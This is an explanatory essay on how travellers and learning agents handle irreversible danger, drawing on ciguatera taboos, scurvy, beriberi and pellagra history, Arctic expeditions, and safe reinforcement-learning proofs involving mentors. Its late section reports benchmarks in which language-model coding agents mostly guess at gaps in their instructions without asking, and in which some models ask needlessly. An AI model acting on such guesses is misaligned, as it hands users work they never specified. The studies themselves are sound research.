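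Women learn the food taboos from one another. When asked how they had learned them, 77 per cent mentioned their mothers, 61 per cent their grandmothers and 37 per cent their mothers-in-law. In two of the villages, almost a quarter mentioned "wise women", respected for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience, and all of them had also learned from other people. About two-thirds of mothers could name a case or two in which forbidden food had harmed a baby, but many named the same few cases. Henrich and Henrich point out that someone who knew only those cases would not have avoided rock cod, shark or red snapper.

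This is good evidence that teaching keeps the taboos going, but it does not show how they began. Henrich and Henrich think that women copied older women who seemed healthy and successful, and that this spread useful taboos over generations. Reasoning may also have helped. Many women describe the forbidden animals as "sliced fish", meaning fish so big that people have to cut them up with a bush knife. An intelligent newcomer who had seen a few poisonings might arrive at the same rule.

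Taboos can also be mistaken. During pregnancy, about a fifth of the women avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Henrich and Henrich suspect that women who had heard conflicting advice extended the taboo on moray eels to freshwater eels. A woman who never eats freshwater eel in pregnancy cannot discover that it is safe. Some taboos elsewhere do harm. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* describes research from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women gave up milk, eggs, fruit and vegetables, and links such taboos to undernutrition. A stranger should therefore treat a local taboo as a reason for caution, but not as proof of danger.

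### A theorem about trying everything

Most people who eat a poisonous snapper survive and can tell others what happened. But when a mistake may be irreversible, a learner cannot simply keep testing until it is sure. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a general result about this problem for reinforcement learners, which are AI systems that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Unlike much research on such systems, their result does not assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, which would let it recover from every mistake.

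The theorem applies to agents that are "asymptotically optimal". Such an agent must eventually do as well as anyone could from the position it is then in. Because it does not know in advance which environment it is in, it must do this in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Past mistakes do not count against it. An agent already in a trap meets the standard, since no other action would get better results from there.

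The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings almost the maximum reward for ever.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it has eaten a type of berry ten times, fallen ill each time and decided never to eat another. In some possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen, eating an eleventh berry brings maximum reward forever. An agent that stopped at ten would never do as well as it could there, so it would fail the standard. It therefore has to eat the eleventh berry, and by the same argument the twelfth, and so on without end. The same reasoning applies to any other course of action the agent keeps having the opportunity to take.

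Suppose that one of those actions has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent each time the agent takes it. The chance of surviving N attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N, the same expression as in the rule of three, which falls towards zero as N grows. With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses any real opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too.

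The theorem still holds for more intelligent agents, because the proof assumes no limit on how fast or how well an agent thinks. Before the eleventh berry, the evidence fits the ordinary environment and the heavenly one equally well, so no amount of analysis can rule out either.

An agent can escape by giving up the guarantee and weighing probabilities instead. In another of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of ½. A second action gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, unless it is a dud that never gives a reward. The agent initially gives a dud a 50 per cent chance, and it values a reward at 90 per cent of the same reward one step earlier. At the start, trying the second action is worth the risk. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt is no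 longer worthwhile. The agent therefore stops trying, and if the rewards would have begun at step 150, it never finds out. This resembles the hot stove effect, although the agent has made no error of reasoning.

The theorem therefore matters less to a stranded party than its title suggests. It applies to an agent that lives forever and must meet a guarantee that no sensible traveller would insist on. A superhuman AI could do well while avoiding most things that look deadly, but it would have to decide which things to avoid before trying them.

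### Prior knowledge, test animals and copies

General knowledge can identify many dangers in advance. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such knowledge is especially valuable when nobody has yet seen any harm. Suppose an adviser knows that one reef species in 20 is dangerous, and that a dangerous one poisons people at one meal in ten. If the party eats an unfamiliar species three times without harm, the chance that it is dangerous is 3.7 per cent. That is much more reassuring than the rule of three, but almost all the reassurance comes from the adviser's starting figure of 5 per cent. If half the species on the local reef are dangerous, the chance after the same three meals is 42 per cent.

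Ciguatera varies in this way. Fijians told Lako and colleagues that coral trout are safe around the island of Cicia but toxic in some other places, and that the longface emperor, once safe at Cicia, has become toxic there. General rules can also miss exceptions. An adviser that warned only against large predators would have allowed bluestripe herring, a small fish that killed four of the 13 people it poisoned in one incident in Fiji in 2017.

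Fijians also test suspect fish by feeding it to cats or dogs, watching whether flies avoid it, or cooking it with a silver coin to see if the coin changes colour. They usually do at least two of these tests. If they are still unsure, older family members eat the fish first, while children and pregnant or breastfeeding women wait. The family needs to know only whether the fish in front of them is safe, not how often such fish are poisonous, so they don't need 300 trials.

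But these tests are unreliable. Lako and colleagues find no scientific basis for the coin test and warn that folk tests often pass toxic fish and reject safe ones. Researchers checked two others, based on how a fish bleeds and stiffens, against a laboratory method and found them only 69 and 55 per cent effective. Human symptoms can take up to 48 hours to appear, a long time to keep fish in the tropics, and the elders' test still puts people in danger.

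An AI could explore in a simulation without endangering anyone. This would work well for dangers it already understood, such as ice too thin to bear a given weight. But a simulation contains only the dangers that its makers put into it, directly or through the laws they programmed. If they had never heard of ciguatera, a poisoning caused by toxins in some reef fish, every snapper on their simulated reef would be safe to eat.

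Cohen and colleagues' own solution is an agent that leaves risky exploration to a trusted mentor, which helps only if it can find one.

Operators can restore software from a copy, which gives it another advantage over Burke. This works for agents in games, where an agent that dies may lose only time. Elsewhere, the restored agent also needs a record of what went wrong, because a copy saved the night before would not include the fatal step and the agent might well repeat it. A copy also protects only the software. If a software adviser had recommended a deadly food to the men at Cooper Creek, restoring the adviser would not have brought them back.

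## Hidden causes

When harm comes slowly or rarely, an agent has too few results to learn from. But an agent can get quick, frequent results and still not know what caused them. A practice is causally opaque when its users cannot see why it works or which of its steps matter. Henrich introduces the idea through cassava, according to the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* Cassava's harm is also slow to appear, so lemon juice is a clearer example of opacity alone. A sailor with scurvy starts to recover within days of drinking it, yet for almost two centuries nobody knew which part of the juice cured him.

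Opaque practices are also hard to copy from their products. In *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, Zwirner and Thornton had people make and improve baskets. They argue that someone who finds a simple discarded tool can often work out how its maker built it, but that this becomes less plausible as the construction becomes more opaque. For example, someone can see a basket's weave by looking at it, but cannot see from a maize cake that the cook boiled the maize with ash.

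Scurvy, beriberi and pellagra are all vitamin deficiencies. In each case some people were preventing the disease long before anyone could explain how, while doctors elsewhere pursued the wrong cause.

### Scurvy

In 1747 the Scottish naval surgeon James Lind divided twelve sailors with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. The two who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began to issue lemon juice across the fleet in 1795. The navy's hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and only two from 1806 to 1810.

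In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes. Both fruits are sour, so people who thought the acid was the cure had no reason to distinguish them. But lime juice contains much less vitamin C, and storage destroyed some of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made voyages so short that a weak remedy was usually enough, according to the science magazine BlueSci (2010). *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes the general point that people who copy a technique without knowing the reason for it can keep succeeding until conditions change, and then do not know what to adjust.

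On George Nares's Arctic expedition of 1875–76, two men in a sledging party developed scurvy within days of leaving the ship, and half the men were sick within five weeks, according to Neatorama's *The Lost Cure for Scurvy* (2010). When rescuers reached them, lime juice helped the sick men much less than usual. Some of the men who had stayed on board and taken their lime juice every day also fell ill. Afterwards some doctors blamed food poisoning or an infection.

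In 1911 Edward Atkinson, a doctor on Robert Falcon Scott's last Antarctic expedition, lectured his companions on scurvy. He favoured the theory that bacteria caused it by making the blood acid, according to an essay on the blog Idle Words (2010). The expedition had a sodium salt ready to make the blood more alkaline, although naval surgeons had once prescribed acid for scurvy. The men also heard that lime juice "only helps to prevent" the disease.

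The evidence against this theory was already four years old. Holst and Frölich (1907), in *Experimental Studies Relating to Ship-Beri-Beri and Scurvy*, had been studying beriberi among ships' crews by feeding poultry one-sided diets. When they gave guinea pigs nothing but bread, groats or unpeeled grain, the animals developed something that looked like scurvy. The paper describes 64 guinea pigs that died after 18 days or more. Fresh cabbage or lemon juice prevented the illness. Guinea pigs, like people but unlike most mammals, cannot make their own vitamin C.

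Garrison, Morton and Norman point out in *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works* that guinea pigs also let researchers compare the strength of different foods against scurvy. In 1918 researchers used the animals to show that lime juice was only about a quarter as strong as lemon juice. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932.

### Beriberi

Beriberi causes weakness, paralysis and often death. Bourassa, Bergeron and Brown (2021), in *A fresh look at thiamine deficiency*, quote 1,500-year-old Chinese medical texts that attributed it to gases entering the body through the feet. In the nineteenth century, surgeons in the Dutch East Indies found beriberi in 60 per cent of Javanese sailors but 1 per cent of the Europeans on the same ships. The two groups ate different food, but they also differed in ancestry and probably in how they lived on board.

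In 1884 the Japanese naval doctor Takaki Kanehiro tested food more directly. He had a ship repeat a voyage on which many men had fallen ill with beriberi, this time with less rice and more meat, and the disease almost disappeared. Takaki wrongly credited the extra protein.

Christiaan Eijkman, a Dutch doctor, went to Java in 1886 to look for a microbe that caused beriberi. This was a sensible guess, since Robert Koch had recently found the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and cholera. According to Bourassa and colleagues, Eijkman did not know about the earlier findings on diet. Exposing chickens to body fluids from beriberi patients did not give them the disease. But in 1889 he noticed that chickens fed polished white rice developed a similar illness, while those fed brown rice did not. Their feed had changed by accident. They had been eating leftover white rice from the military hospital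 until a new cook refused to supply army rice for civilian use.

The chickens' illness seemed to come from their rice, but there were two possible explanations. Polished rice might contain a poison that the outer layer neutralised, as Eijkman first thought, or it might lack a nutrient that the outer layer supplied. An 1897 survey of prisons in Java found that beriberi was common where prisoners ate white rice and very rare where they ate brown, which fit both explanations. In 1901 Eijkman's successor, Gerrit Grijns, ruled out a poison in rice as the only cause by producing the same illness in chickens fed no rice, only meat that he had heated for hours. The loss of a nutrient could explain this result. The nutrient was thiamine, which chemists isolated in 1926.

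### Pellagra

Adding wood ash to maize prevents pellagra, a niacin deficiency that causes a rash on skin exposed to the sun, then diarrhoea, dementia and death. Most of the niacin in maize is bound to larger molecules that the human gut cannot break down, and an alkali such as ash or mineral lime frees it. Cooks in Mexico and Central America have simmered maize with one or the other for thousands of years. The alkali also loosens the skins and makes the dough hold together, so cooks can see reasons to keep the step even though they can't see its main benefit, preventing pellagra.

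Maize reached Europe without this step. The Spanish doctor Gaspar Casal described pellagra among poor peasants in 1735, and by the early twentieth century it was killing thousands of people a year in the American South. A commission reported in 1914 that the disease was probably infectious.

Joseph Goldberger of the US Public Health Service took over the problem that year. He noticed that asylum inmates and orphans got pellagra but the staff did not, which is odd for an infection. He added milk, meat, eggs and beans to the diet at two orphanages in Mississippi, and the disease almost disappeared there. This did not rule out a germ, because good food might have helped the children resist it. So in 1915 Goldberger put eleven healthy convicts, who had volunteered in return for pardons, on a diet made up largely of maize, white flour, rice and syrup. Within about six months, six of them had the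 rash. In 1916 he and his colleagues injected themselves with patients' blood and swallowed the patients' skin scales and excrement, and none of them developed pellagra.

Goldberger died in 1929 without knowing what the missing substance was. He had found that dogs on a similar diet developed a disease called black tongue, and in 1937 Conrad Elvehjem cured it with nicotinic acid, or niacin. Doctors soon used niacin to cure pellagra in people. Milk also prevents pellagra, though it contains little niacin. This was unexplained until 1945, when researchers found that the body can make niacin from tryptophan, a component of protein that is plentiful in milk and scarce in maize.

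### Which delays better reasoning could have cut

Some of these years went by because nobody used the existing evidence, and others because nobody had seen the deciding fact.

| | What better reasoning could have brought forward | What someone still had to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Scurvy | Comparing fresh lemons with stored lime juice, from 1876 | That guinea pigs get scurvy (1907) |
| Beriberi | Comparing people on white and brown rice, well before 1897 | That chickens fall ill on white rice (1889), and on overheated meat without rice (1901) |
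| Pellagra | Asking why maize eaters in Mexico stayed healthy, from 1735 | That nicotinic acid cures black tongue in dogs (1937) |

Lind's trial was evidence against acid as the cure for scurvy. One pair of patients took vinegar and another took dilute sulphuric acid, and neither pair recovered as the citrus pair did. His results gave no grounds for treating all sour juices as equal. After Nares's expedition, giving fresh lemons to a few scurvy patients would have shown whether the fruit or the navy's juice was at fault.

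No one in 1876 could have deduced that guinea pigs get scurvy, because their vulnerability comes from a gene that their ancestors happened to lose. Someone had to observe it, but the discovery didn't have to come 160 years after Lind's trial. A good planner could have put a dozen species on dry grain at once and watched them for a couple of months.

Niacin is a harder case. Chemists had been making it since the nineteenth century, so a bottle of it could have cured Goldberger's patients in 1915. But so far as anyone knew, any of thousands of other compounds might have cured them too. Researchers narrowed the choice by splitting liver and yeast into fractions and testing which ones cured dogs. A superhuman AI could have chosen better fractions and used fewer dogs, but it would still have needed to run some of these tests.

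### Improving a wheel without understanding it

People can also improve a tool without understanding how it works. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on this, in which French university students tried to make a wheel roll as fast as possible down a sloping track a metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes 12^4, or 20,736, possible arrangements.

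The wheel's speed depends on how strongly it resists turning and how much of a push its weights give it at the start. Weights close to the axle make it easier to turn, because resistance grows with the square of the distance from the centre. A weight in the outermost position, about 37 centimetres out, resists some 33 times as much as one in the innermost position, at 6.5 centimetres. But a weight placed far out at the top or on the downhill side gives the wheel a push at the start, so the fastest wheels balance these two effects.

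The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries, and everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster. On their last try, first-generation students averaged 123.6 metres an hour and fifth-generation students 145.7, out of a maximum of about 154. The average test score was 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. Guessing would have scored about 3.3.

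In another 14 chains, each student could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels improved no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other worse.

Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues examined this effect more closely in *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025). They divided 200 people into five groups of 40 and gave four of the groups a theory before they used the wheel. Of those who received a misleading theory, 30 per cent still wrote it down after five tries with accurate feedback, while nobody in the group without a theory did. People were about as willing to act on the misleading theory as on the correct one. Similarly, doctors who believed that bacteria caused scurvy tested remedies for bacteria.

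An inherited theory also helped when it was right. At the end, 45 per cent of those who received the correct theory gave it as their own, whereas none of the 40 who worked alone discovered it.

The form in which knowledge is passed on also matters. Perez and Derex (2026), in *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, asked 400 people to assign eight guests with unknown preferences to eight rooms. Some inherited a finished arrangement from an earlier participant, and others inherited only a rule of the form "X and Y must be neighbours". In ten attempts, people given a rule tried an average of 9.2 different arrangements, as many as people who inherited nothing, while those given a finished arrangement tried 7.8. Both groups beat their predecessors by a similar margin. Correct rules also became more common over successive participants when people passed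 on rules, but not when they passed on arrangements. A newcomer who learns why a recipe works may therefore be better able to change it than one who learns only the recipe.

### What Hadza bow makers know

The Hadza of northern Tanzania depend on bows for most of the meat they eat. Boys start imitating bow makers at about three, and over 95 per cent of men own a bow. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes a study of what the Hadza know about their bows, published that year by Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood. Harris and Wood lived with Hadza hunters for several months and interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps.

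The researchers asked each man how small changes to a bow, such as a stronger pull or a greater distance between the string and the inside of the bow, would affect the speed of the arrow or the noise of the shot. They then compared the answers with engineering research. The men understood some of the trade-offs but not others, and seemed to follow custom in some of their design choices. Older men did no better than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out.

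This is stronger evidence than the wheel, because the men had made and used these bows all their lives. It shows that people can keep making an excellent tool while understanding only part of its mechanics. It is weaker evidence about how the bow became so good, since whoever introduced a feature may have understood it well. Harris himself says the two theories, one based on causal understanding and the other on accumulated culture, can be compatible.

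### The case for technical reasoning

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon think that technical reasoning plays a much larger part in how tools improve. They define it as the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects and to apply what one learns to new situations. In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Reynaud complain that most accounts concentrate on social skills, such as imitation and teaching, and play this ability down.

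They also found a possible flaw in the Lille wheel experiment. For each pair of wheels, the students could answer "no difference", which was never correct. A student who assumed all three answers were equally common might choose it a third of the time and lose those marks. For *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's team rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle, removed that answer, wrote two longer tests and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. The team got a similar result in *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, where participants received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors.

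A third group, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, tested 90 people in Gothenburg in 18 chains for *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024). Scores on the paired-wheel test rose slightly and were unrelated to the speed of a person's wheels. But the written theories, rated from 0 to 4, improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that people learn to build wheels during the task but are tested on comparing pictures of them. The flat scores in Lille may therefore be due more to the test than to the students' understanding.

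The psychologist Olivier Morin argues in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that the Lille students had a real but imperfect understanding of the wheel, because they avoided changes that would have made it worse in both respects. Each chain made only 25 tries, about 0.1 per cent of the possible wheels, so blind luck probably doesn't explain how well most chains did.

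In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes accepts much of the Lyon team's evidence but doubts that technical reasoning is anything more than ordinary reasoning applied to physical things. The participants also lived in modern Western societies, and children in Vanuatu copy pointless steps more faithfully than children in the United States do. The way students in Lyon work with a wheel may therefore not be typical of how people elsewhere learned to make bows.

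This dispute is about how much ordinary people understand, and it doesn't limit what a better reasoner could work out. The wheel obeys mechanics that physicists have known for centuries. Given its weights and dimensions, a superhuman AI could calculate a nearly perfect design before the first roll, then use a roll or two to correct for friction. A bow is more complicated, but an AI could change one feature, shoot, and measure the arrow's speed within minutes, so it would soon understand the bow too. Vitamins were different because the cause was a substance that nobody had yet detected.

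### Telling rival explanations apart

An agent that is choosing between two explanations, A and B, can update its beliefs like this:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if A is true) / P(result if B is true)

If both explanations make the result equally likely, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not move, however long the agent thinks.

Men on Nares's ships fell ill despite taking lime juice. One explanation, A, is that citrus prevents scurvy but the navy's juice was too weak. Another, B, is that citrus never prevented it. Both predict the illness, so another hundred cases like theirs would not help anyone choose between them. Now suppose a doctor gives sick men fresh lemons, and each man has a 90 per cent chance of recovering within a week if A is true and a 10 per cent chance if B is true. One recovery multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and three multiply them by 729. A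 superhuman AI might think of this test at once and need only three patients where a committee would want fifty, but it would still have to wait a week to see whether they recovered.

Sometimes the deciding result is already in someone's records, and an AI that had read them all could skip the test. From the admissions at Haslar, for example, it would have considered A very likely from the start.

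The formula compares only the explanations that the agent has thought of. Doctors who considered only infection, bad air and poison as causes of a dietary deficiency could have run a flawless test and still reached a wrong answer. An AI could probably list more explanations, including that a food lacks something the body needs in tiny amounts, but it would still need test results that count against the others.

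At Cooper Creek, the main explanations for the men's decline were starvation and the enzyme in nardoo, and King's recovery fits both. Doubling one man's nardoo for a fortnight might have shown which was right. He should have grown stronger if he was merely starving and could digest it, or got worse if the enzyme was harming him. But his extra share would probably have had to come from the other two men.

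## Asking the people who live there

Burke's men could have skipped such an experiment if the Yandruwandha had taught them how to live on the creek. Finding a ten-step recipe by experiment can take hundreds of thousands of trials, but a cook who already knows it can demonstrate it in an afternoon.

### Amundsen and Rae

Roald Amundsen's crew learned this way on King William Island, and they had far more time than Burke's party. According to Library and Archives Canada's *Roald Amundsen Navigates the Northwest Passage*, Amundsen met ten groups of Inuit there over two winters. His first teacher was Teraiu, an older man who spent the first winter beside the ship with his wife and son. Early in 1904 Amundsen and three of his men began meeting outside Teraiu's hut every morning to learn to build with snow, at first only by watching. By the end of February they could usually build a hut for four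 in an hour and a half. On their first sledge journey they slept warmly in one while the temperature outside fell to −62 °C.

That journey still failed. The sledges dragged as if through sand, and the men turned back after covering seven miles in two and a half days. Amundsen later wrote that it was best to copy the Inuit and coat the runners with ice, but his men had not yet learned how. Later in March a group of Netsilik watched him and a companion build a hut, laughed until they cried, and took over the work. In the second spring two of the crew completed an 800-mile sledge journey, according to Princeton University Library's *Amundsen*.

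The crew learned to build a usable snow hut in less than two months, but it was over a year before they were making long journeys. They could learn slowly because they could always go back to a ship full of food. They also had plenty to trade. Canadian Geographic lists knives, needles and matches among the things they gave the Inuit, as well as food when the Inuit needed it.

John Rae, a Scottish surgeon with the Hudson's Bay Company, had an even longer apprenticeship. He worked in northern Canada for ten years before his first Arctic expedition in 1846, and spent most of that time learning local customs, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia. He enthusiastically adopted Cree survival methods. Even so, he spent his first Arctic winter in a bitterly cold stone house like those in his native Orkney. Orkneyology's *John Rae* says his frozen clothes and beard thawed for the first time in weeks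 when he visited some Inuit friends. They then taught him to build snow houses.

Rae could ask questions because his party included two Inuit interpreters, Ooligbuck and his son William. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography lists them with his ten company men. After fifteen months he brought everyone out in good condition and heavier than before, according to the Manitoba Historical Society's *Dr. John Rae*.

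Both expeditions show that adults can learn much of a foreign way of life in months if someone will teach them. They do not show how often asking works, because both are famous successes and both had guns and good equipment. Rae's stone house shows that ten years of local know-how from one region may not be enough in the next.

### Why an informant's answer can fall short

People cannot always explain what they do well. The cooks who said that adding wood ash to maize was only a custom did not know what the ash did. Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have the skill but have not put it into words. Amundsen thought that finding the right snow for building took long experience and almost an inborn talent, and his men never became very good at it. Someone learning this kind of skill has to watch and practise, because asking questions is not enough.

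Informants may also leave out something important. Amundsen promised Teraiu a big knife for building a hut large enough to hold two loaded sledges. The hut collapsed within two days. The Norwegians did not know to heat the inside so that the snow would set, and Teraiu had not told them. Amundsen thought Teraiu had kept quiet to earn a second knife. But Teraiu blamed movement of the ice under the hut, and he may have assumed that everyone knew about the heating. The Norwegians could not tell whether he had tricked them, overlooked something or made an honest mistake.

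Language was a problem even for Amundsen, who had been among the Inuit for months. When he asked a man from a new group to lend him some dogs, using the word he had learned from the first group, the man took a long time to understand him. The crew and the younger Inuit gradually developed a mixed dialect, but Amundsen still could not follow some of the older people.

Burke reached Cooper Creek without an interpreter because his last guides had left him at Bulloo. In the chapter reproduced by the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association, Philip Clarke points out that Aboriginal guides knew most about their own country and its language, and that expeditions would eventually travel beyond that country. Dick, the guide who had saved Lyons and Macpherson, was the only interpreter for a later party, but he slipped away because he was afraid of the people further north.

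Finally, people may not want to help. Three extra adults need a lot of food, and the Yandruwandha wanted even King to leave until he made himself useful.

### Copying every step

If nobody can say which steps in a recipe matter, a newcomer should begin by copying all of them. Suppose there are ten steps, and the newcomer thinks each has a 90 per cent chance of being useless. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten are useless is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so skipping them all carries about a 65 per cent chance of leaving out something that matters.

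Whether to leave out a step depends on the chance *p* that it matters, the harm *H* from leaving it out if it does, and the effort *c* of doing it. Leaving it out makes sense only if *p* × *H* is less than *c*. Letting grated cassava stand for two days takes no effort, so even a small chance that it prevents paralysis is reason enough to do it. Scraping, grating and washing the roots takes hours, so finding out whether a shorter method would work is more useful.

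Steps can also depend on one another. Amundsen found that Inuit winter clothing worked much better than European clothing, but only if he wore the whole outfit. Reindeer skins let air circulate and dried easily, whereas woollen underclothes soaked up sweat and stayed wet. Someone who wore the coat over woollen underclothes might wrongly conclude that the coat didn't work.

Newcomers should also copy what people eat with a food, such as the fish that the Yandruwandha ate with nardoo. Copying everything means copying some useless habits, and sometimes harmful ones, such as food taboos that leave pregnant women undernourished. Once newcomers have enough to eat and a reliable way to detect effects early, they can leave out one step at a time and see what changes.

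### Mathematical guarantees for an agent with a mentor

An agent that must learn everything by trial cannot be sure of avoiding traps. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies an agent that can instead let an adviser choose a move and watch what happens. In Kosoy's example, one action earns a reward of 1 every round, while the other leads to a trap, a state with no reward ever again. In a second possible world, the two actions are swapped. Without help, the agent cannot work out which world it is in by reasoning, and a wrong first move traps it permanently. If it knows that the adviser avoids traps, it can tell which action is safe by watching the adviser choose once.

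The general method works like this:

1. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves.
2. It picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while.
3. Before each move, it checks whether the adviser would sometimes make that move according to every hypothesis still on the list. If so, it treats the move as safe.
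4. Otherwise it lets the adviser choose, then updates its beliefs. It removes hypotheses that have become very improbable.

Kosoy proved a limit on the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best possible plan. If the agent plans over a period 10,000 times as long, the limit on total regret grows 1,000-fold, so the limit on the average loss per move falls to a tenth. The number of times the agent needs the adviser grows only about tenfold, so it asks about a thousandth as often.

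The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small chance of making the best long-term move in any situation. Otherwise it can be mediocre, and the agent can end up doing better than its adviser. The proof covers only a finite number of situations, actions and hypotheses, and it holds only if the true hypothesis is on the agent's list.

A traveller never meets exactly the same situation twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows for endless new situations, but assumes that an action that is safe in one is nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent learns to imitate a mentor. It asks for help whenever its situation is too different from those in which the mentor has shown it the action it is considering. Over a long enough period, its total risk of catastrophe gets arbitrarily close to the mentor's, and it asks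 less and less often.

This result also requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues proved that without this condition, an agent that asks for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the positive result from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor.

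However, the agent may need a very long time to become independent. According to the 2025 formula, if one number is enough to describe a situation, the limit on how often the agent asks halves when the period becomes 16 times as long. If a situation takes ten numbers to describe, the period must be about four million times as long to halve the limit. An actual agent might learn faster, but the proof does not guarantee it.

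Both guarantees depend on the quality of the mentor. Plaut's ensures only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, so the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes. If Kosoy's adviser sometimes made fatal moves, the agent could wrongly treat those moves as safe. Both models also assume that the mentor always has an answer and is willing to give it, which isn't true of many real informants. Knowledge from a mentor can also go out of date. If a reef fish that used to be safe becomes toxic, as the longface emperor did at Cicia, an agent that had learned the old rule would recognize the fish and have no reason to ask again.

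### Whether language-model agents ask

The agents in these proofs follow a fixed rule for when to ask. Agents built on language models have to notice for themselves that they are missing something, and in early 2026 they were bad at it. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps or contradictions into the instructions for each of the 300 programming and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. Agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question was about one of these problems.

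The results for the database tasks were as follows. An agent solved a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

| Model | Solved with all the facts | Solved when it had to ask | Problems it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

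The GPT models usually guessed instead of asking, while Gemini asked more but aimed its questions less well. Many of the gaps became visible only after the agent started work. Claude found 61 per cent of them when it could explore the database, but only 11 per cent from the task description alone. Similarly, Wills went looking for a nardoo tree because he did not know enough about the plant to ask whether it grew on one.

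Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale Labs' ranking on *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3. The top score is about twice Claude Opus 4.6's 38.3. Opus 4.6 had a lower combined score in the original paper, so scores in the ranking and the paper are not directly comparable.

Instructions also make a difference. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents, in which a harness supplies the model with tools and instructions. Telling OpenAI's Codex firmly that it must ask, along with other changes, raised its success rate from 7 to 53 per cent. The best adjustments for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its rate only from 3 to 15 per cent. Claude Code tended to infer answers from existing code, and it improved more when the instructions forbade that.

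Asking about the right things remains difficult for AI models. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of four leading models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers. The tasks left out some facts that would change the best plan and others that would not. The models uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the important facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the unimportant ones, so their questions only slightly favoured the important facts. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) analysed 609 questions that agents asked while using computers for simulated people. Only 24 per cent were about a requirement the person had left out, while 53 per cent were about something the person had already said.

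Asking a good question can also fail, because the person asked may not know the answer. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, not knowing that the website had data only for 2024. The agent trusted their answers and failed every time.

Models sometimes ask for help too often as well. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) describes a test in which the penalty for help was so large that asking was sure to lower the score. Seven models still asked for help on 20 to 96 per cent of questions. Training can improve these habits. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions and covering more of the gaps. It then solved more tasks, and what it learned from one kind of task helped with the other.

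### What greater intelligence would add

A superhuman AI could ask better questions than Burke did. It could ask who should not eat nardoo, what people ate with it in the last drought, and whether anyone had fallen ill after preparing it differently. People can often answer such questions from memory, even if they can't explain why they prepare nardoo in a certain way. The AI could also ask the same thing in several ways and watch whether people's actions matched their answers.

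A superhuman AI would probably also learn the language faster. It could remember every word it heard, along with what people were doing at the time, and work out the grammar from fewer examples. But it could not hear more speech than its hosts produced, and Burke and Wills never spent more than a few days at a time with the Yandruwandha. The Dig Tree mentions that Wills had started by pointing at people and learning their names. Some of the most useful questions needed hardly any words. An adviser might have told Wills to hold up a piece of nardoo bread and then follow the women when they went to gather more, which could have saved most of the week the men spent looking for the plant.

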